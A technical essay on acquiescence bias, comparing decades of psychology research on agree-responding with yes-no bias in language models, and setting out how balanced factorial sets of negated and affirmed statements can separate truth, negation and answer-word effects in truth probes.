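A researcher without truth labels is in much the same position as a psychologist with a questionnaire, who cannot look up how sociable a respondent really is. Psychologists have had to work out from the answers how much of a score comes from the format, and have argued about it since the 1940s.

According to Messick's *Response Sets*, the psychologist Lee Cronbach defined a "response set" in 1946 as a habit or temporary inclination that leads someone to answer differently than they would if the same content came in another format. Examples include guessing freely, avoiding the extremes of a scale and agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

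Cronbach had already studied the tendency to agree in true-false exams, which are closer to a truth probe than personality questionnaires are, because the right answers are known. Suppose a strong student knows 90 per cent of the answers, a weak student knows 50 per cent, and both guess "true" on four fifths of the rest. On items where "true" is right, they score 98 and 90 per cent. On items where "false" is right, they score 92 and 60. The gap is 8 points on the true items and 32 on the false ones, which is why, in Messick's account, acquiescence makes the true items a worse test and the false items a better one. If the exam has equal numbers of both, the totals are 95 and 75, the same as if both students had guessed evenly.

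### How large the effect is in people

The usual estimate of agreement bias in surveys is around 10 per cent. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) takes this figure from a 1999 review by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, where it is based on several comparisons. Across ten studies, an average of 52 per cent of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite. Across another seven, an average of 22 per cent agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10 per cent disagreed with both. Answers to pairs such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing" should have a strong negative correlation, but the average across more than 40 studies was only −0.22. The correlation is the weakest evidence of the three, because careless answers also pull a correlation towards zero. But carelessness alone would not make people agree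 with both statements twice as often as they disagree with both.

Agreement bias also appears on questions of fact. People answer yes-no and true-false questions correctly more often when the right answer is "yes" or "true", and when they say they are guessing, they choose "true" more often than "false". Hill and Roberts point out in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* that research on false beliefs relies heavily on such questions.

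*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* summarises one explanation of agreement bias, in which understanding a statement involves briefly and automatically accepting it. The respondent may then reconsider the statement, which takes effort, and someone who skips this step agrees with everything. This fits the finding that people acquiesce more when questions are hard or when they are tired. Another possible explanation is deference to a higher-status interviewer, but about as many studies have failed to find the expected link with social status as have found it.

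### Was it a myth?

In the 1960s, psychologists disagreed about whether acquiescence mattered much. The debate centered on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-false questionnaire for clinical assessment. *Acquiescence and the Factorial Interpretation of the MMPI* (1960) reviewed the available factor analyses, which look for a few hidden variables behind many answers. The more of a scale's items were keyed "true", the more closely the scale followed the largest factor, and four of these correlations were above 0.85. *Response Styles and the Assessment of Psychopathology* attributed about three quarters of the variance that the scales shared to two styles, acquiescence and a preference for desirable answers.

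These correlations have another possible explanation. Dicken (1967), in *'Acquiescence' in the MMPI*, examined the inventory's original item pool and found that content and keying were far from independent. If items about one kind of symptom are mostly keyed "true" and items about another mostly "false", a factor that seems to reflect keying may instead reflect symptoms. A truth probe fitted only on affirmative statements has the same weakness, because t and c coincide for those statements.

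Leonard Rorer made the general case against response styles in "The great response-style myth" (1965). *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), which disagrees with him, identifies his main point as the finding that different measures of acquiescence barely correlate. If people who agree too much on one questionnaire do not do so on the next, acquiescence is not a general response style.

Critics replied that the measures were at fault. On a balanced scale, a researcher can add up the raw agreements without reversing any items (summing a instead of t × a in this report's codes), so that the trait being measured largely cancels out and the tendency to agree remains. These totals were internally consistent, even on scales whose items were not especially ambiguous. In later averages, acquiescence on one set of items correlated with acquiescence on an unrelated set at 0.34 for agree/disagree questions,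 0.37 for true/false and 0.16 for yes/no. These correlations are well above zero but too low for a single fixed trait, so both sides were partly right.

How much acquiescence matters also depends on the questionnaire. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* concluded that it was a major factor on scales of authoritarianism, which used ambiguous items all scored in one direction, but not on the MMPI. Like Messick, the paper interpreted the bias as something people do when they are uncertain. *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance* (2010) searched for studies testing whether indicators of any kind of response bias help to correct other scores. It found only 41 and described the subject as still controversial after a century.

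### Balanced scales and what they cost

Balanced scales became the standard remedy partly because they work whichever side of this dispute is right. Suppose a respondent's sociability raises their answer to "I enjoy parties" by 1 and lowers their answer to "I would rather spend the evening alone" by 1, while their tendency to agree adds 0.5 to both. They answer 1.5 and −0.5. Reversing the sign of the second answer gives 0.5, and the average is 1, their actual sociability. The researcher doesn't need to know how strongly the respondent tends to agree, or whether the tendency is a stable trait.

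The cancellation assumes that both items attract the same amount of agreement. If the reversed item added only 0.2, the average would be 1.15. *Measuring single constructs by single items* considers an exact match between the two kinds of item unlikely, especially since reversed items often contain a negation. It still recommends balancing the two kinds because this allows a rough measurement of indiscriminate agreement. Cancellation also applies only to totals. In *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, the scale scores controlled for acquiescence automatically, but a model of the individual items fitted well only when it included an added variable for acquiescence.

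Reversed items can introduce errors of their own. A respondent who misses the "not" in "I am not sociable" responds to the core proposition instead of the full statement, much as some probes do. If even a small proportion of respondents read carelessly, their answers can create a separate factor for the reversed items. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for building questionnaires, warns about these false factors and advises using reversed items sparingly and being especially careful with simple negations.

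*How does item wording affect participants’ responses in Likert scale* tested how mixing positively and negatively worded items affects reliability, using four versions of a questionnaire on learning burnout. One version had the original mixture, one had the mixture reversed, one had only positive wording, and one had only negative wording. The researchers fitted statistical models that could separate burnout from the effects of positive and negative wording. The reliability of the burnout score, which would be 1 without measurement error, was 0.92 with only positive wording and 0.93 with only negative wording. It was lower with mixed wording, at 0.65 in the original version and 0.73 in the reversed one.

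When every item points the same way, a consistent tendency to agree makes the answers more consistent and so raises measured reliability. These figures therefore do not show that the one-directional versions measured burnout better. The mixed versions expose wording effects that the one-directional versions cannot separate from burnout. Some of the drop in reliability probably does reflect worse measurement, though. *Reverse-Coded Items Do Not Work in Spanish* cites an experiment in which reversed items lowered a standard measure of consistency by 10 to 20 per cent. The experiment's author preferred reversing the order of the response options to rewording the items.

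A reversed item may also measure something slightly different from the original. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* gives the example of a researcher who sets out to measure one concept but may end up measuring two related ones, fitness and fatigue. Adding "not" keeps the content closer, but it doesn't control for one kind of acquiescence. Some people may agree with any statement, while others accept any characteristic as true of themselves and therefore reject statements that deny it. The second group agrees with "I am sociable" and disagrees with "I am not sociable", so a scale balanced by negation scores them as very sociable. Pairing "I am sociable" with "I am reserved" would reveal the bias, because they would agree with both. Different reversals therefore control for different biases, and researchers designing truth probes must likewise choose between negating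 a statement and changing the answer word.

### Do language models prefer "yes"?

Braun tested five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. The 7,595 questions came from nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five wordings. A neutral version offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The other four asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?", and took "Yes" or "No" as the answer. If the models acquiesced as people do, they would answer "yes" more often than they chose the corresponding option, A, in the neutral version.

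In English, the opposite happened. The table gives the percentage of answers for the neutral version and three of the yes-no wordings.

| Model | Option B, neutral | "No", plain question | "No", "Do you agree?" | "No", "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 41 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20 | 62 | 58 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12 | 29 | 25 | 47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48 | 63 | 62 | 8 |
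| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 58 | 43 |

Every model answered "no" more often than it chose option B in the second and third columns of figures, and all but Llama-3.3-70B did so in the last. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers significantly, but in no consistent direction. An earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues, which used older models and only 176 questions on this point, found no clear pattern in English either.

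The last column supports the conclusion less well than it seems to. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is option A. Llama-3.1-8B chose option A for 86 per cent of the neutral questions, so to be consistent it should have answered "no" 86 per cent of the time, but it did so only 41 per cent of the time. All five models said "no" less often than consistency required. The agree and disagree wordings form a balanced pair, so a consistent model would say "yes" exactly half the time. The figures in the table imply that GPT-4o said "yes" 49 per cent of the time and the other four models between 60 and 65 per cent.

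Even this reversal is uncertain, because Braun's detailed results don't match the summary for the disagree wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the detailed results count 1,480 answers as equivalent to option A in just three of the seven English tasks, but the summary gives 1,390 for all seven. If "yes" and "no" are swapped in the summary for this wording, the balanced calculation gives a preference for "no" in three models and for "yes" in two.

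The neutral version is also a doubtful baseline, since it always listed option A first. On one task, Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether contract clauses set a cap on liability, which 623 of the 1,246 clauses did. In the neutral version it answered "Cap" for all but five clauses. Asked a plain yes-no question, it answered "yes" for 456, which was too few, but its accuracy rose from 50 to 80 per cent. Much of the apparent shift towards "no" on this task was therefore a correction of an extreme bias towards "Cap". On another task, recognising definitions, the model answered "yes" 1,231 times when the right number was 691. With the same pair of answer words, it leaned towards "no" on the first task and "yes" on the second.

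In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova avoid the baseline problem by using questions with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. They tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two sets of about 2,000 questions. One set asked about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gave a sentence of context and asked about it. They measure bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions, so the score runs from −1 to +1.

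When the models were given only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on general-knowledge questions, but three leaned towards "no" on questions with context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples also reversed the direction of the bias for some families. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased on average than their counterparts without that training, by between 0.04 and 0.17.

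Bhatt and Ivanova tried two corrections. In the first, they measured how strongly a model favored "Yes" over "No" without a question and subtracted that preference. This was unreliable, and it reversed the average bias in three of the four combinations of dataset and prompt. In the second, they measured the average preference on part of a dataset and used it to adjust the answers to the rest. This nearly eliminated the average bias and slightly improved average accuracy in all four combinations. The preference therefore depends on the questions as well as the two words, so a correction has to be measured on similar questions. The second correction assumes that half the right answers are "yes", as does the calibrated prompting that Burns and colleagues compared with CCS.

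### Reverse-keyed personality items

Language models can also show agreement bias on personality questionnaires. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites work by Sühr and colleagues in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". On a balanced scale, such a model would score in the middle and appear to have a moderate personality, even though its answers contradict each other. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) reports a finding by Peereboom and colleagues that factors in models' answers mainly followed the direction in which items were scored rather than the traits the items were meant to measure.

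That resembles the old MMPI result and is open to some of the same objections. Agreeing with every item would produce such factors, but so would handling negation poorly, or preferring flattering answers if the items in one direction are more flattering. The evidence shows that scores designed for people can fail with models, but it doesn't show that models have human-like acquiescence. The yes-no results change direction, which suggests that models don't have it.

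### From the model's answers to a probe's score

If a model favors "yes" or "no" in its output, that is a reason to check a probe for the same bias, but not evidence that the probe has it. The output preference concerns which word the model would choose next. In a contrast pair, the researcher has already written the answer, and the probe reads the model's activations at or after that word. That word may have no effect on the probe's score even if the model nearly always answers "no". A probe fitted on badly chosen data can also learn to detect "Yes" in a model with no output bias.

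The output results suggest checking whether the answer word's effect on a probe's score changes with the dataset or the prompt. Centring removes a preference that is the same for every question, much as Bhatt and Ivanova's second correction does. But if the effect varies, means taken from one set of texts will be wrong for another, and a probe that was free of the effect where it was fitted may show it elsewhere. Detecting this requires measuring the effect separately in each dataset and template, with correctness held constant.

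People acquiesce most when they are unsure of the answer. Something similar may happen in models, though this is only a conjecture. If the answer word affects a probe's score most when the model hasn't learned the fact, the effect will be smallest on statements about famous cities, the kind researchers prefer for testing truth probes. Testing statements about obscure cities as well would show whether the effect is larger there.

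## Building a balanced set and computing the separate effects

To measure the answer word's effect with correctness held constant, a researcher needs texts in which the two vary independently. The same goes for negation and the core proposition. A balanced set meets this need by presenting every fact in all eight combinations of core proposition, polarity and answer word. Adding and subtracting average scores then gives each effect separately. The procedure has six steps:

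1. Choose facts that the model knows.
2. Write each core proposition in a true version ("The city of Paris is in France.") and a false one ("The city of Paris is in Australia.").
3. Negate both versions, which makes four statements.
4. Place each statement in a template and attach each answer word, which makes eight texts.
5. Repeat this with several templates.
6. Put all the texts about a fact in either the training set or the test set, never in both.

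With 100 facts and five templates, this makes 4,000 texts. Most of the steps involve a choice, and every option leaves some confound behind.

### Facts and their false versions

Marks and Tegmark used cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries, and left out city-states and cities that share a name. A more direct way to check whether a model has learned a fact is to let it complete the sentence. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tried this on 200 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 64 of them correctly. This is a lower bound on the number of facts it has learned, because a model may continue a sentence in another way even when it has learned the fact. A direction fitted to the differences between true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 well-known facts, but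 0.792 on 250 from CounterFact. Facts that the model gets wrong are still useful as a separate comparison group.

The false version should differ from the true one in a content word, so that falsehood and negation don't coincide. Adding "not" at this step would also shift the position of everything after it, as Vicidomini points out.

The way false words are chosen can make some words more common in true statements than in false ones. China has many large cities, so if a researcher picked false countries evenly from a list, most statements ending in "China" would be true, and a probe could learn the country instead of the truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew each false country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements, which balances the countries on average. Swapping the endings of two true statements balances them exactly. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Sydney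 is in Australia" give the false versions "Paris is in Australia" and "Sydney is in France". Every city and every country then occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one, so no single word predicts truth, although the familiarity of the pairing still does.

### Negation by "not" or by antonym

Negating a statement with "not" is mechanical and leaves the other words unchanged, but it always adds the same word. In a balanced set, true and false statements contain "not" equally often, so neither the extra length nor the word itself can be mistaken for truth. Both still contribute to the effect of polarity, which may then have little to do with the meaning of negation.

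A control that adds a harmless word can separate the two. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) used texts that the model under test completed by repeating the verb, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to …". Changing "is happy" to "isn't happy" should stop the repetition, while changing it to "is very happy" should not. For BERT-base, an older model that fills in blanks, the negation stopped 3.6 per cent of the repetitions and "very" stopped 25.5 per cent. BERT-large would have looked much better without the control, since the negation stopped 44.7 per cent, but "very" stopped 42.9 per cent. Only in RoBERTa-large did the negation stop far more repetitions than "very", at 64.7 against 26 per cent. For the city statements, "is located in France" would serve the same purpose as "very", since it adds one word without changing the meaning.

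Using an antonym avoids the extra word. Marks and Tegmark have one set of statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and another with "smaller". The two versions of a statement are exact opposites only because the sets leave out equal numbers. Many antonyms aren't exact opposites (something that isn't hot needn't be cold), and many statements, including those about cities, have no natural antonym.

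Using an antonym does not necessarily remove the effect of polarity either. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation in multilingual models, counted 49 of its Chinese examples as ineligible, including 44 in which a prefix or an antonym expressed the negation. The study's intervention on negation still flipped the model's output in 30 of those 44, which suggests that models handle some antonyms much as they handle an explicit "not".

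*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) mixes several kinds of opposite so that a probe can't rely on one cue. For "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", it has "Water is not composed of hydrogen and oxygen", "Water contains no hydrogen atoms" and "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon". This variety is useful for training but makes it harder to compute the separate effects, because the nitrogen sentence contains no negation and is coded here as an affirmative statement with a false core proposition. A researcher who wants several kinds of negation should code each kind separately.

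Negated sentences collected from ordinary text differ in content from affirmative ones, although collecting them would be easier than writing them. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), a simple classifier that read only the preceding sentence predicted whether a negation would follow with 57.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Writing an affirmative and a negated version of each statement removes this weak association.

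### Answer words and the order of options

"Yes" and "No" are short, common and natural after a question, but "No" is ambiguous after a negated statement. "True" and "False" are clearer there, since "True" after "The city of Paris is not in Australia" can only mean that the statement is right. However, "True" is close in meaning to the property the probe is supposed to find, so a probe may respond to it more strongly than to "Yes". "Correct" and "Incorrect" have the same drawback, and "Incorrect" also contains a negative prefix.

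Either pair combines the word itself with the verdict it expresses. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them in the written answers of ten models to twenty moral dilemmas. The questions asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, and listed "yes" first in half the forms and "no" first in the other half. When "yes" came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, where negative values favor "no". Averaging over both orders left −0.70, the preference for the word "no". The other −0.21 was a preference for whichever option came last.

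GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed nearly unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and varied their meaning and order independently. The model was biased toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever label it had, so swapping the question and the order of the options can miss a bias.

This matters less for a probe than for a survey of a model's opinions. A probe's score may rise because of the word "Yes" or because the text affirms something, but in either case it rises equally for true and false statements, and the calculation below removes the increase. Neutral labels are needed only to find out which of the two causes it. Jayabahu drew new labels for every trial, with instructions such as "reply L if the value is 0, or K if the value is 1". In one Mistral-7B model, probes could then read the true bit and the prescribed letter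 separately, with AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.975. The disadvantage is that the model has to apply the code, so if a probe fails on such texts, the reason may be that the code is difficult.

If a template always contains "Answer Yes or No", "Yes" is also always the first option. *BayesBench* (2026), which tracks how models update their judgements as evidence arrives, runs each two-option question twice with the labels swapped and averages the results. A contrast pair can also omit the list of options, since the researcher writes the answer.

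Both halves of a contrast pair should end with the same token, such as a full stop, and the probe should read the activation there. Vicidomini compared true and false statements with and without a final full stop. At layer 0, where the model has not yet processed anything, the AUROC has to be 0.5 if the last token is always the same. Without the full stop it averaged 0.534 across six models, because the probe had access to the differing final word. This problem would be far worse in contrast pairs, where every text would end in one of the same two words. The full stop keeps the probe from reading the answer word's own token, but in later layers the model may have copied information about that word forward to the full stop.

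### Templates and the train-test split

All eight versions of a fact need exactly the same template, because a probe can otherwise learn to detect differences between templates. *CogBias* (2026) looked for representations of cognitive biases by comparing ordinary prompts with prompts that also contained an instruction to avoid the bias. The probes were over 99 per cent accurate on held-out texts, but they had learned to detect the instruction, even in early layers. A second version gave both conditions the same instructions and structure, and varied only whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged the bias. Accuracy was still above 98 per cent for three of the four groups of biases. This is better evidence that the probes detect representations of bias, though the two conditions still differ in a few words.

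If the template changes along with the property of interest, no later analysis can separate their effects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), recommends keeping everything else in the template fixed and adding the condition that the original design left out. If a data set contains affirmative statements only on their own and negated ones only after "Is the following correct?", the researcher has to add affirmative statements after the question and negated ones on their own.

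With several templates, the researcher should compute the effects separately for each, using the same fitted probe throughout.

The way texts are split between training and test sets can make a probe's accuracy misleadingly high or low. If the training set contains "Paris is in France. Yes" in one template and the test set contains it in another, a probe that memorises which texts about Paris were correct will score well. If the eight versions in a single template are divided between the two sets, accuracy can fall below chance, as it did when Marks probed a model with shuffled weights. Putting all versions of a fact in the same set avoids both problems, and Vicidomini likewise never splits a true/false pair. Facts whose endings were swapped with each other, like those about Paris and Sydney, also have to be in the same set.

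The layer should also be chosen using only the training data. Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels "true" and "false" within pairs and repeated the entire analysis, including the search for the best layer. Although the labels were meaningless, the best layer still had an average AUROC of 0.588.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A probe gives a score of 2.4 to "The city of Paris is in France" followed by "Yes", and −0.7 to the same statement followed by "No". Let d be the "Yes" score minus the "No" score, here 3.1. A positive d means the probe scores "Yes" higher. This first subtraction cancels whatever affects both scores equally: the topic, the length of the statement, the template, and any effect of "not" that is the same for both answers.

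*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, already uses such a difference. It follows a model's response with the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and supplies the answer "Yes." in one copy and "No." in the other. It then subtracts one probe score from the other to remove any bias specific to the context.

Suppose that the average of d over many facts is as follows.

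| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 3.1 (Paris is in France) | −1.9 (Paris is in Australia) |
| Negated | −0.7 (Paris is not in Australia) | 0.3 (Paris is not in France) |

On affirmative statements, the probe favors "Yes" for the true ones and "No" for the false ones, so its AUROC is 1 if we ignore the variation between facts. On negated statements it gets every answer wrong, and its AUROC is 0. Pooling the four cells gives an AUROC of 0.75, because the true statement has the higher d in three of the four possible true-false pairs. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might think the probe worked fairly well on both kinds of statement.

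The four averages come from the formula

d = 0.2 + 1.0t + 1.5c + 0.4p,

where t is the truth of the statement, c that of the core proposition and p the polarity. For "Paris is not in Australia", t is +1 while c and p are both −1, so d = 0.2 + 1.0 − 1.5 − 0.4 = −0.7. A researcher would know only the four averages and would have to work out the four coefficients. Each is a sum of the averages with the signs below, divided by 4.

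| Effect | Affirmative true (3.1) | Affirmative false (−1.9) | Negated true (−0.7) | Negated false (0.3) | Sum | Sum ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Statement truth, t | + | − | + | − | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Core proposition, c | + | − | − | + | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Polarity, p | + | + | − | − | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Among the affirmative statements, true minus false is 3.1 − (−1.9) = 5.0. The constant preference for "Yes" and the effect of polarity are the same in both cells, so the subtraction cancels them and leaves twice the sum of the truth and core-proposition effects, 2 × (1.0 + 1.5). Among the negated statements, true minus false is −0.7 − 0.3 = −1.0. This is twice the difference between these two effects, 2 × (1.0 − 1.5), because a true negated statement has a false core proposition.

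Adding 5.0 and −1.0 cancels the effect of the core proposition and leaves 4.0, which is four times the effect of truth. Subtracting −1.0 from 5.0 cancels the effect of truth and leaves 6.0, which is four times the effect of the core proposition. The affirmative cells average 0.6 and the negated cells average −0.2, so the effect of polarity is half the difference, or 0.4. The effects of truth and the core proposition cancel in both averages because each includes one true and one false statement.

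The constant, 0.2, is the answer word's own effect, and it means that the probe slightly favors "Yes" on average. The polarity coefficient measures how this preference differs between affirmative statements, where it is 0.6, and negated ones, where it is −0.2 (a slight preference for "No"). The coefficient of t measures how much the score depends on whether the completed text is correct, which is what the probe is meant to detect.

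The probe ranks false negated statements above true ones whenever the core proposition has a larger effect than truth. If the core proposition's coefficient were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the probe would rank both affirmative and negated statements correctly, but the gap between true and false would be 3.8 for affirmative statements and only 0.2 for negated ones. Almost half of the 3.8 would come from the core proposition. Without variation between facts, the AUROC would be 1 for both kinds of statement, so this problem would be visible in the coefficients but not in the AUROC.

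The calculation cannot separate truth from anything that correlates with it in both polarities, such as being widely believed, so the coefficient of t includes those effects too. The coefficient of c likewise includes the effect of the word pair's familiarity.

### From one example to many facts

Statisticians would call this a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several two-valued factors. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define an effect as the average result in half of the cells minus the average in the other half. Their effects are therefore twice the coefficients above. They multiply the signs of two factors to get the signs for their interaction. Statement truth, t = c × p, is such an interaction, and the correctness of a completed text is a three-way interaction, c × p × a.

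Running only some of the combinations to save work can therefore make the effect of correctness impossible to separate from the effect of the template. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, describes a product-stability experiment that tested four factors in eight runs instead of sixteen by setting the fourth factor equal to the product of the other three. Applying this design to c, p, a and the choice between two templates would put every correct text in one template and every incorrect text in the other. The design suits experiments in which three-way interactions are negligible, but here the three-way interaction is the effect of interest. Researchers should run all the combinations, which takes little extra work with texts this short.

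Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an experimenter can usually observe a unit under only one of the possible treatments, so the effect on any single unit remains unknown. But a researcher can give a language model with fixed weights all eight versions of a fact without one version influencing another, and can therefore compute four coefficients for each fact. These are worth checking because an average truth effect of 1.0 could mean that every fact has an effect near 1.0, or that half have an effect of 2.0 and the other half, perhaps the ones the model never learned, have none.

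The coefficients for single facts also give the margin of error. If the truth effect had a standard deviation of 1.2 across 100 facts, the standard error of its average would be 1.2/√100 = 0.12. The sample size is the 100 facts, not the 4,000 texts. Huang makes the same point about 1.35 million answers to at most eighteen dilemmas per comparison. More answers make the averages for those dilemmas steadier but give no information about other dilemmas.

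### Polarity-aware CCS

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, November 2025) applies a related design to contrast-consistent search (CCS). The researchers trained ordinary CCS probes on pairs of opposed statements and measured whether the outputs for the two statements were consistent. Each pair contrasts a harmful statement, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles", with a safe one, such as "Women excel in leadership roles". Many of the statements are value judgements without a factual label, so the results concern the separation of harmful from safe statements rather than true from false ones.

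Each pair gives four inputs, because "Yes" or "No" follows each statement. Write S⁺ and S⁻ for the probe's outputs, between 0 and 1, on the safe statement with "Yes" and with "No", and H⁺ and H⁻ for those on the harmful statement. The first metric is

polar consistency = ½[(S⁺ − H⁻)² + (S⁻ − H⁺)²] × sign(S⁺ − H⁺) × sign(H⁻ − S⁻).

Affirming a statement should have the same output as denying its opposite, so both squares should be small. The signs make the result negative if the probe prefers the safe statement under one answer word and the harmful statement under the other. Despite the name, the ideal value is therefore zero, not a high number. (The printed formula has a misprint in its last factor, which subtracts a quantity from itself. The version here follows the definition in the paper's text.) The second metric is

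contradiction index = S⁺ × H⁺ + S⁻ × H⁻.

The contradiction index is large if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Its ideal value is zero, as is that of polar consistency. If the outputs are S⁺ = 0.92, S⁻ = 0.08, H⁺ = 0.11 and H⁻ = 0.89, the polar consistency is about 0.001 and the contradiction index is 0.17.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters on three data sets. The "mixed" set has 622 pairs, some made by negation and others by rephrasing. The "not" set has 1,250 statements, paired so that one is meant to negate the other. The third set is a control that replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles".

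Separation was much better in models with at least 2 billion parameters. The probes classified at least 75 per cent of the statements correctly in 28 per cent of these models' layers, but in only 1.6 per cent of the smaller models' layers. Among the larger models' layers that reached 75 per cent, the median polar consistency was 0.055 and the median contradiction index was 0.410. Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate and scored lower on both metrics.

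In the larger models, the "mixed" and "not" sets gave similar results, with average differences of 0.030 in polar consistency and 0.073 in the contradiction index. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the two metrics far more, by 0.274 and 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the metrics respond to the meaning of negation rather than to surface patterns.

### Testing the metrics and the control

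A simple way to test the metrics is to calculate them for probes whose behavior we already know.

| Probe | S⁺ | S⁻ | H⁺ | H⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favors the safe statement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always favors the harmful statement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 0.5 to everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gives 0.4 to everything | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 |
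| Detects only the answer word | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 |

A probe that always outputs 0.5 has ideal polar consistency and a contradiction index of 0.5, not far above the median of 0.41 for layers that separate the statements well. A probe that always outputs 0.4, the constant with the lowest CCS loss, has an index of 0.32, which is better than that median. This is partly because the real probes were not very confident. A probe that output 0.7 where it should output 1, and 0.3 where it should output 0, would separate the statements perfectly and still have a contradiction index of 0.42.

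The contradiction index detects a probe that responds only to the answer word. In pairs made by strict negation, it would also detect a probe that responds only to the core proposition, because both statements share it and get the same outputs. The index can't distinguish these two faults. Polar consistency is unstable for both. It is 0 when the outputs are exactly equal, but a slight variation can change it to about +0.64 or −0.64.

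A probe that only detects the word "not" would do best on the two metrics. Suppose a probe gives 1 to affirmative statements with "Yes" and negated statements with "No", and 0 to the rest. If one statement in each pair contains "not", both metrics are zero for every pair. Only the classification accuracy reveals the problem. In the "not" set, 52.8 per cent of the harmful statements and 47.5 per cent of the safe ones contain the word, so this probe would classify about 53 per cent correctly. Sadiekh and colleagues warn against relying on a single metric and recommend reading both alongside the accuracy. The calculations above support this, and suggest that accuracy is the most informative of the three measures.

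The "ttt" control also cannot distinguish a probe that understands negation from one that has only learned to look for the token "not". "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" keeps the label "harmful", although the remaining words now sound favorable, so either probe would do worse on such sentences. The control can show only whether "not" matters at all. In one DeBERTa model trained to detect hate speech, both metrics hardly changed with most placeholders, which suggests that the probe relied on other words in the statements.

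In further trials with "moo", "eps", "urm", "432" and a row of slashes, the choice of placeholder had no consistent effect on the two metrics, but accuracy always fell in models that had initially separated the statements reasonably well. Replacements with real words would be more informative. An adverb that doesn't change the meaning, like the "very" that Kletz and colleagues used, would show the effect of an extra word. A different negation, such as "never", would show whether the result depends on the token "not".

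"Women excel in leadership roles" is not the strict negation of "Women are not suited for leadership roles", and the two differ in several words. The statements in the rephrased pairs may not be opposites, so a model could label both false without being inconsistent.

Sorting the pairs in the "not" set by which statement contains the negation would give the four cells of the worked example, with "safe" in place of "true". The same additions and subtractions would give separate effects for safety, polarity and the answer word. But the affirmative and negated safe statements would come from different pairs, so differences in topic would not cancel within each item the way they do when every fact appears in all eight versions.

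## Telling the truth direction from the polarity-sensitive direction

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a truth probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell and fitted mostly to affirmative statements got most negated statements wrong. A probe that detects whether the core proposition is true, ignoring the negation, should reverse its answers in this way.

Marks and Tegmark's city statements, with and without "not", have become the usual data for studying how probe scores reverse under negation. Part of the reversal comes from the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probe scores with a floor, the score that a predictor reaches from the text alone, without a language model. For a predictor fitted on the affirmative city statements and tested on the negated ones, the floor is 0.35, where chance is 0.5, probably because words that are more common in true affirmative statements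 are more common in false negated ones. But Poulis and colleagues found values near 0 in some layers, far below 0.35, so the wording can't explain the whole reversal.

### Two directions instead of one

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that a model's activations contain two truth directions. For a statement without an answer word, the activation over the last token is approximately

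h = μ + t × t_G + t × p × t_P.

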